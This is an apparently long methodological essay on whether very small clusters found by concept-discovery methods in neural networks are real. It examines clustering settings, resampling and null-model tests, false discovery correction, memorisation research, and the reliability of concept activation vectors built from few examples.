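The extra centre could go to a single outlier. If the outlier is at distance *D* from the centre of a large cluster, this reduces the total squared distance by almost exactly *D*<sup>2</sup>. The extra centre could instead split a large group in two. If the group has *N* points that follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s* along its longest direction, splitting it through the middle reduces the total by about 0.64*Ns*<sup>2</sup>.

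With ACE's average of 290 segments per cluster, the outlier gets its own cluster only if it is more than about 13.6 standard deviations away. A tight group of three needs to be only about 7.9 away, and a group of ten about 4.4, because each member adds to the saving. So a rare pattern can be clearly different from everything else and still end up in a large cluster.

*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, also takes 50 images per class and cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, but it makes ten clusters by default instead of 25 and lets the user change the number. With ten clusters, the average size is 725, and an outlier would have to be about 21.5 standard deviations away to get its own centre. With 100 clusters, the average would be about 73, and the required distance would be about 6.8 standard deviations if the spread of the groups stayed the same. In practice,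 more clusters would also make each group tighter, so changing *k* would have an even larger effect.

The algorithm doesn't compare all these options, and its result also depends on its starting centres. If the outlier is a starting centre, it will usually keep its own cluster, because no other point is near enough to join it. A common starting rule called k-means++ makes this more likely, because it tends to pick points far from the centres already chosen.

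A high *k* also splits groups that people would consider one concept. Ghorbani and colleagues found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all with similarly high importance scores. They leave open whether the network represents the three differently or the clusters should be merged into one "ocean" concept. They also tried affinity propagation, which sets the number of clusters automatically, but it typically produced 30 to 70 clusters that they then had to merge. They got their best results from k-means with 25 clusters.

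The choice of algorithm can affect the number of small clusters even when *k* stays the same. Hawasly and colleagues made 600 clusters from the same language-model activations with k-means and with agglomerative clustering. The agglomerative method starts with each point in its own cluster and merges the most similar groups until 600 remain, so a point unlike the other groups can stay in a tiny cluster. This method produced more small clusters than k-means and a longer tail of very large ones. Its median cluster size was 275 words, compared with 319 for k-means.

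Hawasly and colleagues then counted the clusters in which at least 95% of the words belonged to one grammatical category, such as past-tense verbs. For parts of speech, about 60% of the k-means clusters met this threshold, compared with 48% of the agglomerative ones. This is some evidence against the agglomerative clusters in general, but not against the small ones in particular. A rare pattern may also be real without matching a standard grammatical category.

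When Hawasly and colleagues increased the data for k-means from 245,000 to 906,000 tokens and kept 600 clusters, the share of part-of-speech categories they recovered rose from 60% to 75.5%. Collecting more text may therefore be a better way to find missing concepts than raising *k* on the same text, which can simply split existing groups.

### How HDBSCAN sets a minimum

HDBSCAN, the density-based method that Bäuerle and colleagues chose, applies its minimum cluster size roughly as follows:

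1. For each point, it measures the distance to a near neighbour, such as the fifth nearest. This distance is short in crowded regions and long in empty ones.
2. It treats two points as at least as far apart as the larger of their two neighbour distances.
3. It connects all the points into a tree and breaks the links from longest to shortest, so that one big group gradually comes apart.
4. Whenever a group splits, it counts both sides. If both reach the minimum size, they become two new clusters. If one side is too small, its points drop out and the other side continues as the same cluster.
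5. It selects the final clusters from the resulting family tree and leaves all other points unclustered.

HDBSCAN can lose small groups before it applies the minimum cluster size. Two copies of a photograph may have almost identical activations, but if the fifth-nearest neighbour of each is far away, the second step treats the copies as far apart. With a setting of five, HDBSCAN therefore misses almost all pairs, however tight they are.

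The user can select the final clusters in two ways. The "leaf" option takes the clusters at the ends of the tree, which are the smallest and most uniform. The default option, "excess of mass", gives each cluster a score that rises with its number of points and the range of distances over which it holds together. It keeps a large cluster if that cluster's score is higher than the combined scores of the smaller clusters inside it. Bäuerle and colleagues chose the leaf option because they wanted small, uniform groups that are easier to understand by eye, so this choice partly explains why they found many small clusters.

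A minimum cluster size of five also implies a minimum prevalence, which depends on the sample size. A pattern with 200 examples in the full training set has only about a 5% chance of appearing at least five times in a 1% sample (12,000 images). Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of about 55,000 images, where the expected number of examples is about 9.2. The method must also put at least five of those examples in the same cluster.

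Bäuerle and colleagues kept the minimum at five because it worked well for the networks and sample sizes they tried. They also found that larger samples generally produced more and finer clusters. This may be because rare patterns gradually pass the fixed minimum, or because a larger sample gives the method more points from which to form accidental groups. We can't tell which from the number of clusters alone.

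How a researcher summarises the activations can matter as much as the minimum cluster size. In an image network, each unit produces a grid of values, one for each location, and Bäuerle and colleagues reduce this grid to one or two numbers before clustering. They compared three summaries in an early layer of one network, using the same clustering method each time. With each unit's average, images with an artificial white background formed three clusters. With the average and standard deviation, most of these images fell into one cluster. With only the highest value, the white-background images joined others that merely had bright areas.

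Some methods exclude both very small and very large clusters. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clusters data from language models by linking similar points into a graph and growing a group outward from a starting point. The group is very small if the starting point is isolated, and contains most of the graph if the starting point is in the dense main body. The procedure repeatedly removes the points it has visited and aims for groups of reasonable size. It excludes isolated points and excessively large groups, so its results can't show whether isolated points are meaningful.

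### A radio receiver without separate groups

In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the method of Bäuerle and colleagues on ResNet-50, an image classifier, and DeepRx, which estimates transmitted bits from a received radio signal. They could not find a public version of the method's software, so they wrote their own.

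With the original settings (leaf selection and a minimum cluster size of five), HDBSCAN left 73–95% of the images and 59–97% of the radio signals unclustered. Tuononen and colleagues tried a more detailed summary of the activations and a different distance measure, but these changes did not solve the problem under the same settings. They also note that Bäuerle and colleagues did not report how many inputs remained unclustered.

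An unclustered image may still contain a learned concept. The full image sample had 12,832 images from 1,000 classes, or about 13 per class. A pattern found in a third of one class's photographs would have about four examples, below the minimum. Many unclustered images could therefore contain patterns that are common in the full training set. This explanation wouldn't apply to the radio signals, which have no such classes.

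Tuononen and colleagues published results for every combination of minimum size and selection option for one layer of the receiver. The results in this table all come from the same 40,000 simulated signals and the original way of summarising activations.

| Minimum size | Leaf: clusters | Leaf: unclustered | Excess of mass: clusters | Excess of mass: unclustered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 585 | 37,151 | 7 | 721 |
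| 5 | 101 | 38,947 | 3 | 1,614 |
| 7 | 43 | 39,231 | 3 | 11,007 |
| 13 | 18 | 39,360 | 6 | 37,495 |
| 19 | 9 | 38,802 | 5 | 37,334 |

Raising the minimum cluster size from three to five reduces the number of leaf clusters from 585 to 101. Keeping the minimum at five but changing the selection option reduces the number of clusters to three. The number of concepts found in this layer therefore depends mostly on the settings.

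The three clusters in the second row have 7, 38,373 and 6 members. Tuononen and colleagues describe the large one as incoherent and the small ones as likely spurious. The small clusters may be partly due to a default in the HDBSCAN package they used, which prevents it from returning a single cluster containing all the data. If the data form one group, the package must either split that group or return no clusters. Every result in the table has at least three clusters, and every published setting for this layer produced at least two.

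The two quality scores rank the clusters differently. HDBSCAN's persistence score, which measures how stable a cluster is, was 0.01 and 0.00 for the two small clusters and only 0.12 for the large one. A second score, which measures how dense and well separated a cluster is, was higher for the small clusters (0.18 and 0.26) than for the large one (0.06). A few points can easily look compact by chance, so a researcher who relied on the second score alone might have preferred the clusters that Tuononen and colleagues distrust.

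The published details give one reason to doubt that the two original small clusters are spurious. The simulation used two models of how a signal travels from transmitter to receiver, each for about half of the data, but all 13 signals in those clusters came from the same model. If the clusters had nothing to do with the travel model, the chance of this would be about one in 4,000. That figure overstates the evidence, because comparing several properties makes it more likely that one will match by coincidence. The revised method produced seven small clusters, whose 52 signals were split almost equally between the two models (25 and 27), as we would expect from accidental groups. I think "likely spurious" is a fair judgement for those seven and less certain for the original two.

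Tuononen and colleagues instead found a continuous band. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, the signals lay along a path that followed the signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how strong a signal is compared with the noise around it. This makes physical sense, because traditional receivers also adjust gradually as noise increases, without switching to a different mode. The network seems to have learned an important property of its inputs, but it represents that property as a quantity that varies smoothly.

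A clustering method can still split such a band. The signals ranged from −10 to 25 decibels, so k-means with 35 clusters might divide them into slices about one decibel wide. Each slice would have over 1,000 members with similar activations, and a researcher could accurately describe one as "signals at about 7 decibels". But the boundaries would depend on the number of clusters, so using 20 clusters instead would move them.

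Small clusters can arise on a smooth band by chance. If 40,000 points fall uniformly at random along a line, there will be about 31 runs of five neighbours that take up only a tenth of their usual space. A method that looks for dense groups of five could pick out some of these. The number would be different for real activations, which have many more dimensions, but the example shows why the minimum cluster size needs to depend on the amount of data. It is better to set the minimum by comparing the result with a null model with the same number of points than to use a software default.

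Reducing the data to fewer dimensions before clustering can make the problem worse. UMAP, one method for doing this, sometimes splits continuous regions. On another layer of the receiver, Tuononen and colleagues used UMAP to reduce the activations to five dimensions and got 1,176 clusters from about 24,000 signals, with no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP they got 139 clusters from about 19,000 signals, and these were easier to interpret because they lay towards the low and high ends of the signal-to-noise range. The plots of the continuous band also relied on UMAP, but because UMAP is known to create false gaps, a continuous band is more believable than separate clusters would be.

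A small cluster may also be the sparse end of a continuous range. Suppose a network responds to how much snow is in a photograph, and only three photographs in the sample show a blizzard. Those three may form their own cluster because few photographs fall between them and ordinary snow. The network has learned the pattern and may use it, but it would be wrong to list "blizzard" as a separate concept. Adding photographs of moderately heavy snow would help to check this. If their activations fill the gap, the three blizzard photographs belong to the range.

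## Testing whether a small cluster would appear again

A small cluster is more credible if it appears again in new data, in a different sample of the old data, or in another run of the method. Each kind of reappearance rules out a different way the cluster could have arisen by accident, but some of the usual tests barely work for clusters of one to three members. None of these tests can show that the network uses the pattern, since a method may isolate the same corrupted file every time.

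### Looking for copies

Copies take little effort to find, and they can make every later test unreliable. Comparing files byte by byte finds exact copies. For cropped or recompressed photographs, the researcher has to compare the images rather than their activations, because a copy and a separate example of the same concept can both have activations close to the original's. In text, a long run of identical words suggests copying.

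If the two mushroom photographs are copies of the same photograph, the pair has a support of one and no longer shows that the ragged ring recurs. The search for duplicates should also cover any data the researcher plans to use later, because a copy of the original photograph in a new collection would join the cluster and look like a replication.

Inputs can also have similar activations without being copies of each other. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) searched language models for groups of related tokens and removed those made up mostly of "dead vocabulary" (reserved or untrained tokens). Such tokens cluster tightly because the model never learned to tell them apart.

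### Assigning fresh data to the old clusters

The researcher keeps the clusters as they are, runs new inputs through the same network, and checks whether any of them belong to the small cluster. This is simple with the codes of Magister and colleagues, because a new node either has the code or doesn't. With k-means, every new point has a nearest centre, so an unusual photograph may be assigned to a singleton's cluster only because all the other centres are further away. The researcher therefore needs a distance limit, but a singleton has no spread from which to set one. One reasonable choice is to base the limit on larger clusters, such as the distance that covers 95% of their members, and to fix it before looking at the new data.

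If a pattern occurs once per sample on average, the Poisson formula gives a probability of *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%, that a fresh sample of the same size contains no example of it. At an average of three per sample, the probability is 5%. A singleton's absence from a fresh sample is therefore only weak evidence against its being a real pattern, especially as its true rate may be far below one per sample.

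Finding no match is stronger evidence that a pattern is rare when the fresh sample is much larger. Suppose a singleton was found in a sample of 12,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, and another 120,000 contain no match. The researcher can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 30 of the remaining images show the pattern. This limit is useful, but a network might still learn something from 30 images.

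Finding a match is stronger evidence than finding none, but a loose distance limit can produce false matches. If the limit wrongly admits one unrelated image in 10,000, the 120,000 new images will include about 12 false matches. The researcher can guard against this by mixing the matches with other nearby images and asking someone to pick out the ones that show the pattern.

Holding back part of the original data is a poor way to test whether a small cluster would appear again. In *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on the clusters found in one part of the data and compare its predictions with a separate clustering of the rest. This can work well for large clusters, but a cluster with only one member has no second member to hold back, so it would fail the test unless the original clustering had missed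 another example.

Nalagatla and colleagues use a simpler version. They split each group of tokens in half, build a detector from one half, and test whether it can distinguish the other half from random tokens. Their score, AUC, is the chance that a true member ranks above a random token. It was between 0.985 and 1.000 across their eight catalogues. But the search had already selected both halves for similarity, so high scores are less impressive than they would be on fresh data.

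### Reclustering resampled data

Another test is to cluster slightly different versions of the same data and see which groups survive. R Documentation's *clusterboot {fpc}* describes a standard procedure:

1. Cluster the original data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample, which has as many random draws as the data has points. Each point goes back after its draw, so some points appear several times and others not at all.
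3. Cluster the sample in the same way.
4. Compare each original cluster, reduced to the members that the sample contains, with the most similar new cluster.
5. Repeat this about 100 times and average the results.

The comparison uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of points in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them. An average of at least 0.75 counts as stable, and at least 0.85 as highly stable. If the average is between 0.6 and 0.75, there may be a pattern, but its exact membership is doubtful. A score of 0.5 or less in a single run means the cluster has dissolved in that run.

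These cut-offs make little sense for a singleton. Compared with another singleton, it scores 1 if both contain the same point and 0 otherwise. If the point has joined a larger cluster of *s* members, the score is 1/*s*, which is 0.003 for a cluster of 290. Even joining one other point gives 0.5, which counts as dissolved.

The point may also be missing from the sample. Each of the *n* draws misses it with probability 1 − 1/*n*, so the whole sample misses it with probability (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 37%. If software counts those runs as zeros, a singleton that reappears whenever its point is drawn will average only 0.63. The table gives the corresponding figures for other small clusters.

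| Members | No member in the sample | All members in the sample | Score if all are present and one outsider joins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 14% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 3% | 0.89 |

For a cluster of three, about 31% of bootstrap samples contain fewer than two distinct members, so those samples can't test whether the members stay together. Drawing 90% of the data without replacement would keep all three in about 73% of samples. But these samples overlap heavily, which makes their results more likely to agree.

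Some methods instead compare two bootstrap samples with each other. *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability* (2016) reports that about 40% of the original points appear in both samples. If a method compares only these shared points, it can include a singleton in only about 40% of comparisons. The paper also describes a version that predicts a cluster for every point, including points missing from a sample. This keeps the singleton in every comparison, but a clustering built from a sample without the singleton can only assign it to a cluster of other points.

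For a singleton, it is better to report how often it formed its own cluster in the runs that contained it, such as 60 out of 63. Even a perfect result would show only that this input is far from the others. Resampling can't supply a second example, so reclustering can't show that the pattern recurs. R Documentation also warns that an inflexible method may return stable clusters that aren't valid.

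A single stability score for the whole clustering doesn't help either. Wycik and colleagues use the adjusted Rand index, which measures how much two clusterings agree on which pairs of points belong together, corrected for chance. Data the size of ACE's, with 25 clusters of 290 segments, has about a million same-cluster pairs. Moving a singleton into one of those clusters adds only 290 pairs, or 0.03%. Wycik and colleagues also report scores for individual clusters and points, because stability can vary greatly within one clustering.

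An unstable small cluster can be hard to interpret. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) grouped survey respondents and compared the original groups with those from 20 bootstrap samples. On average, 73% of assignments agreed, with a range of 49% to 91%. In the worst run, a neighbouring group absorbed the small fifth group. The bootstrap runs averaged four groups, which suggests that losing one was common. The paper attributes the loss of the fifth group to its size and says this does not invalidate the group. That is fair, but an accidental group of the same size might disappear just as often, so the test provides little evidence for or against the group being real.

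### Rerunning the method or retraining the network

Testing a cluster with different random seeds can mean two different things. Rerunning k-means on the same activations with new starting centres tests the clustering. If a singleton vanishes in most runs, the original starting centres probably produced it. Retraining the network from new starting weights tests whether networks trained this way tend to learn the distinction the cluster captures. A cluster that disappears after retraining may still reflect something the original network learned, since the new network may solve the task without it.

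In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the responses of animals' neurons, then clustered the weights that each network assigned to those neurons. For their baseline, they used three networks with different starting weights but the same clustering seed, so the differences came from the networks. They compared which neurons were clustered together, which is sensible because the individual weights in two separately trained networks need not correspond.

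Running a method with different seeds tests its stability only if the seed affects the result. *CPG-PAD* (2026), a paper on attempts to fool face-recognition cameras, extracted 15 visual concepts with three settings and three seeds. According to the paper, its method always starts from the same k-means result, so the seeds add no variation and the figures measure only sensitivity to the setting. The average similarity between matched concepts was 97.1% for the top five, 93.7% for the top ten and 84.4% for all 15, against 5.5% for a random baseline. If each list includes the shorter ones, the last five concepts averaged only about 66%. Averages over the strongest concepts can hide much less stable ones, and we would expect rare concepts to be among the less stable.

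Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a similar problem with the stability reported in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), where every run started from the same dictionary. Features may also match across runs more easily when the dictionary is small. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) matched 93.3% of features across five runs of a 15-unit sparse autoencoder, compared with about 30% reported for large ones.

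Some designs exclude rare patterns from the start. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) looked for differences in style among a language model's responses to each of 20 prompts, repeating the extraction with nine seeds. It kept the two directions with the most variation from each of the 180 runs and rediscovered 82.5% of these 360 candidates. This is good evidence that the main differences recur, but a style that appeared in only one response would rarely produce enough variation to be among the top two.

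Agreement between runs can be a sign of accuracy. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used artificial data with known concepts and found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across runs and recovery of the true concept vectors. But they compared whole dictionaries, so the result does not show that any particular recurring concept is real.

### Comparing with a null model

A cluster can recur and still be no tighter than chance would produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and, using the standard analysis of the time, found apparent responses to social scenes. The paper reproduces the problem in a language model with random weights. Some patterns in the model's activations appear to track whether film reviews are positive when the analysis doesn't correct for the number of tests.

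The right null model depends on which accident the researcher wants to rule out. Heap and colleagues compared against a network with random weights, which rules out structure that appears without training. Shuffling each unit's values among the inputs keeps every unit's range but destroys combinations of units. Rotating the activations, another option in the paper, is useful for methods that examine units one at a time. It would be useless for k-means with straight-line distances, because rotation leaves every distance unchanged.

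The null model must also match the cluster's size. *GCI* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2023) tested a concept-discovery method on 1,000 graphs, half of them blue, a quarter red and a quarter yellow. It scored a description such as "blue graph" by the share of a cluster's graphs that it fitted, and shuffled the graphs among the clusters as a baseline. A random group of one always fits some colour perfectly, so a perfect score is meaningless for a singleton. A random group of two does so 37.5% of the time, a group of three 16%, and a group of eight only 0.4%, so a perfect score is quite impressive for a cluster of eight.

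Nalagatla and colleagues built size matching into their method, Bag of Dims. It reads only whether each number in a token's activation is above or below that number's average over the vocabulary, which gives the token a pattern of plus and minus signs. The method then works as follows:

1. Take each token in turn and find the 60 tokens whose signs agree with it most.
2. Split these neighbours into at most ten clusters, using the positions where their signs disagree.
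3. Discard every cluster with fewer than eight members.
4. Measure how many bits of information the cluster's shared signs save, compared with a random group of the same size and shape. Keep the cluster if it saves at least one extra bit per member.
5. Merge near-identical clusters, then remove dead vocabulary and groups that share fewer than eight sign positions.

A bit is the information in one fair coin toss. Recording a sign that is positive for half of the vocabulary takes one bit per token. If every member of a cluster has the same sign, recording it once for the whole cluster saves space. A cluster of eight must beat its null by at least eight bits, and a cluster of 20 by at least 20.

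Random groups also share some signs by luck, and smaller groups share far more. One of the models has 2,560 sign positions. If the signs were independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, random groups would agree as follows:

| Members | Chance that all share a given sign | Positions shared by luck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 2,560 |
| 2 | 50% | 1,280 |
| 3 | 25% | 640 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 20 |
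| 18 | 0.0008% | 0.02 |

Twenty shared positions would be strong evidence for a cluster of 18 but no evidence for a cluster of eight. A singleton always agrees with itself, and so does its null, so it could never gain the extra bit needed to pass. A pair could pass by sharing far more than 1,280 signs, but the eight-member minimum removes it before the test. Nalagatla and colleagues call the bit test "parameter-free", but the minimum is still a chosen setting.

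When a search has selected the cluster, the baseline should match the search as well as the cluster's size. A random pair agrees on about 1,280 signs, but by chance the best match for one token among 248,000 would agree on about 1,395, and the closest pair in the whole vocabulary would agree on about 1,445. A researcher who searches for close pairs should therefore compare them with the closest pairs from an equally thorough search of meaningless data.

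Nalagatla and colleagues ran such a search on three models with random weights. In 200 attempts per model, they found no features in two models and one in the third. That feature grouped unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo", and it used only five sign positions, too few to pass the final filter. This is encouraging, particularly since Heap and colleagues had found plausible features in random models with another method. But zero in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. If each attempt started from one token, that rate would produce about 3,700 accidental features from a vocabulary of 248,000. These accidental features would be a tiny part of the 682,323 concepts in the largest catalogue, but a researcher judging any one concept would still need separate evidence that it was real.

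### Correcting for thousands of candidates

A *p*-value here is the chance that the null model produces a group at least as tight as the observed cluster. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 clusters of three and accepts every cluster with a *p*-value below 0.05. If all the clusters are accidental, about 50 will pass.

*Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) borrows the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure from genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes at once. The procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted candidates that arose by chance. The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *j* with a limit of *j* × (target rate) / (number of tests). For example, with a target of 10% and 1,000 tests, the limit rises by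 0.0001 at each rank.

| Rank | *p*-value | Limit | Below the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00013 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00035 | 0.0003 | No |
| 4 | 0.00038 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.00090 | 0.0005 | No |
| 6 | 0.00120 | 0.0006 | No |

If no later *p*-value is below its limit, the researcher accepts the first four clusters. This includes the cluster at rank 3, because the procedure accepts every cluster up to the last one whose *p*-value is below its limit. The 10% target holds on average over many studies if the tests are independent. Overlapping clusters can make the tests dependent.

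Small *p*-values require many null groups. With *B* null groups, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out. Twenty are enough for one test at the 0.05 level, but reaching the first value in the table would require about 50,000. With 999 null groups, no *p*-value could be below 0.001, so at least ten clusters would need to have exactly that *p*-value before any could pass.

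Janik and Sankaran used a related method that estimates the null distribution from the candidates, assuming that most are uninteresting. They tested 500 random directions in a small network trained on 2,000 artificial points in three classes. The directions the method selected generally matched the boundaries between the classes. This supports the approach in a simple case, although they tested directions rather than clusters.

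Testing small clusters together with large ones can undo the protection against accidental clusters. Suppose the four accepted clusters are real, the other 996 are accidental, and the researcher adds 100 large, real clusters with *p*-values near zero. These fill the first 100 ranks and raise the limit for the small clusters to about 0.01. About 14 small clusters then pass, about ten of them accidental. The combined list still meets its target, because ten errors among 114 clusters is 9%, but most of the small clusters on it are accidental. Correcting the small clusters separately avoids this.

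## Testing whether the network learned and uses a rare concept

A pattern can recur in every new sample without affecting the network's output, because later layers may not use it. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony et al., 2023) therefore finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, then ranks them by how strongly the output depends on each. But the ranking averages over all the images of a class, so a pattern that decides the output for two images in 1,000 would barely affect it.

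But a network can also learn a pattern from a single training example. To test whether it did, a researcher can retrain the network without that example. To test whether the network uses the pattern, the researcher can change an input or the network's activations and see whether the output changes.

### Why networks fit examples that occur once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a network memorises the label of a training example:

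memorisation = P(correct label when trained with the example) − P(correct label when trained without it)

Suppose networks trained with a certain mushroom photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 20% of the time. The memorisation score is then 0.75. The score is about the label and does not show that the network stores the picture.

The standard theory at the time treated fitting odd examples as a fault that good training should prevent. Feldman argued that it can be necessary for good accuracy:

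1. Each class is a mixture of subgroups, such as bird species photographed from different angles, and many of these subgroups are rare.
2. A network may do badly on a subgroup until it has seen at least one example of it.
3. In a dataset of *n* examples, many subgroups appear exactly once. Some of them make up about 1/*n* of future data, so learning them improves accuracy. Others are so rare that learning them is practically useless.
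4. A single example does not reveal which kind of subgroup it came from. To get the useful ones right, the network must also fit useless ones, including some mislabelled examples.

Feldman considers a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups, where the *i*-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. On average, such a subgroup makes up 0.47/50,000 of future data. Each is tiny, but fitting none of them would add about 7 percentage points to the error in a task with ten classes.

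Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. Estimating one example's memorisation score with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 50 networks trained with the example and 50 without it, so repeating this for every image in a large dataset would take millions of networks. They instead trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, and for each image compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. About 32% of the training images had scores of at least 0.3. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for removing the same number of random images.

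They then looked for memorised training images that raised the chance of a correct label on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found such training images for 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these test images depended on just one training image. In most pairs, the training and test images looked alike. A single training image can therefore affect how a network labels other images, although near-copies in the training and test sets would also produce such pairs.

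Feldman and Zhang also tried a version that needed less computation because it retrained only the last layer, but it failed completely to detect memorised examples. They take this as evidence that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers. Concept discovery methods usually cluster the activations of those layers, so a memorised example may well leave a trace there.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested Feldman's theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare features can also help when a new input combines them. In a more direct test, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared networks trained with and without a penalty that suppresses memorisation, using a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training images.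 With the penalty, the network did not learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while accuracy on larger classes improved in some cases but not others. The penalty may also hinder the learning of rare classes in ways other than suppressing memorisation, but the result fits Feldman's theory and suggests that it applies to patterns with dozens of examples as well as to those with only one.

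The formal theory is less well supported for real networks. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) notes that earlier proofs about single examples used yes-or-no data, whereas neural networks usually process continuous numbers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

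### One unusual feature in one training example

A network that memorises a photograph's label may have learned the whole picture or just one detail. Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) studied whether networks memorise single details in *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*. In their simplest dataset, "two moons", the points form two interlocking crescents, and the network has to classify each point by its crescent. Two coordinates contain all the information needed. Hartley and colleagues added a third coordinate, which was 1 for a single point and 0 for all the others.

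After training, the researchers set the third coordinate to 1 for other points with the same label as the unusual one. The M score is the average rise in the probability the network gives to that label. They counted a network as having memorised the feature if the rise was statistically significant. Of 500 networks with different random seeds, 82.6% passed this test. In another 500, they added random noise to the third coordinate so that the other points also varied along it, and the share fell to 41.4%. This suggests that a network is more likely to learn an unusual feature when nothing else in the data varies in the same way.

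They ran similar tests on images, adding a small letter "A" or the name "JOHN" to one training picture:

| Dataset | Feature | Networks | Share that memorised it | Average M score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two moons | Third coordinate | 1,000 | 65% | 0.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Letter "A" | 10 | 20% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | Letter "A" | 100 | 46% | 0.03 |
| CelebA (faces) | Letter "A" | 10 | 80% | 0.01 |
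| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | "JOHN" | 10 | 60% | 0.007 |

The percentages probably overstate how often the networks learned the feature, because a network that had never seen "JOHN" could still respond slightly to white letters in a corner that is normally black. Hartley and colleagues reason that any significant rise must come from memorisation because the feature occurs only once. But if accidental responses raise the label's probability as often as they lower it, and the test detects nearly all of them, about half the networks would pass without having learned anything from the name.

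The 82.6% for two moons is well above this level, and the average rise of 51 percentage points is too large to dismiss, so some of these networks almost certainly learned from one point. The 41.4% with added noise could be entirely accidental, as could the X-ray result, where the average rise was 0.7 percentage points. Training more networks without the feature and then inserting it in the same way would show how many responses are accidental.

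This evidence shows that a network can learn a pattern that appears in only one example, but not that every network will, because some networks learned the unusual point and others did not, although only the random seed differed. A learned singleton may also be useless. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, points out that networks probably memorise all very atypical examples, but that some of these do not noticeably help with any test example. A researcher therefore has to test the particular network, and a positive result will not show that the pattern recurs.

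### Fitting a concept direction to very few examples

The usual first test of whether a network uses a concept is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), developed by Kim and colleagues. It fits a direction, *v*, that separates the concept examples from random ones, and checks whether moving along *v* raises the class score. For each image of the class, TCAV computes the slope ∇*h* · *v*, where ∇*h* lists how fast the score changes with each unit's activation. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive slope, and a concept passes if its average score over runs with fresh random examples differs significantly from 0.5. Only the sign of each slope counts, so a concept can score 1 even if its effect on every image is tiny.

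With only one to three examples of a concept, the classifier can easily overfit. In a layer with 500 units, a flat boundary can almost always separate any three images perfectly from 30 others, so the classifier's accuracy on these images is no evidence that the three share a concept. A singleton has no second example on which to check the classifier.

The direction also absorbs everything accidental about the examples. In a simple version of the method, it is the difference between the average activations of the two sets. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the random variation in this difference is

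Σ<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub> + Σ<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>2</sub>

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of random and concept examples, and Σ<sub>1</sub> and Σ<sub>2</sub> describe how much the activations vary within each set. A million random examples would make the first term negligible but leave the second unchanged.

Suppose that each of the 500 units varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the concept shifts the activations by 5 along one direction, which is a large effect. With *n* concept examples and very many random ones, the fitted direction is the true shift of length 5 plus an accidental part of length about √(500/*n*). With one concept example, the accidental part has a length of about 22.

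| Concept examples | Angle between fitted and true directions | Share of squared length due to the concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77° | 5% |
| 3 | 69° | 13% |
| 10 | 55° | 33% |
| 20 | 45° | 50% |
| 30 | 39° | 60% |
| 100 | 24° | 83% |

Real activations usually vary along far fewer independent directions than there are units, so the problem may be less severe in practice. With 50 such directions instead of 500, the angle for a single example would be about 55°.

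Ghorbani and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues for their figure of 10 to 20 examples, but the "small number" of pictures Kim and colleagues describe is 30 per concept. Whether 10 to 20 are enough depends on how strongly the concept affects the layer and how much else varies. Neither figure supports using the score on a cluster of one or three examples.

The score can have the wrong sign even if the network uses the concept. Suppose that, in the same example, moving along the true concept direction raises the class score one fifth as fast as moving in the direction that raises it fastest. The class score would then fall along the fitted direction for about 16% of singletons, 4% of groups of three, and fewer than 0.1% of groups of ten.

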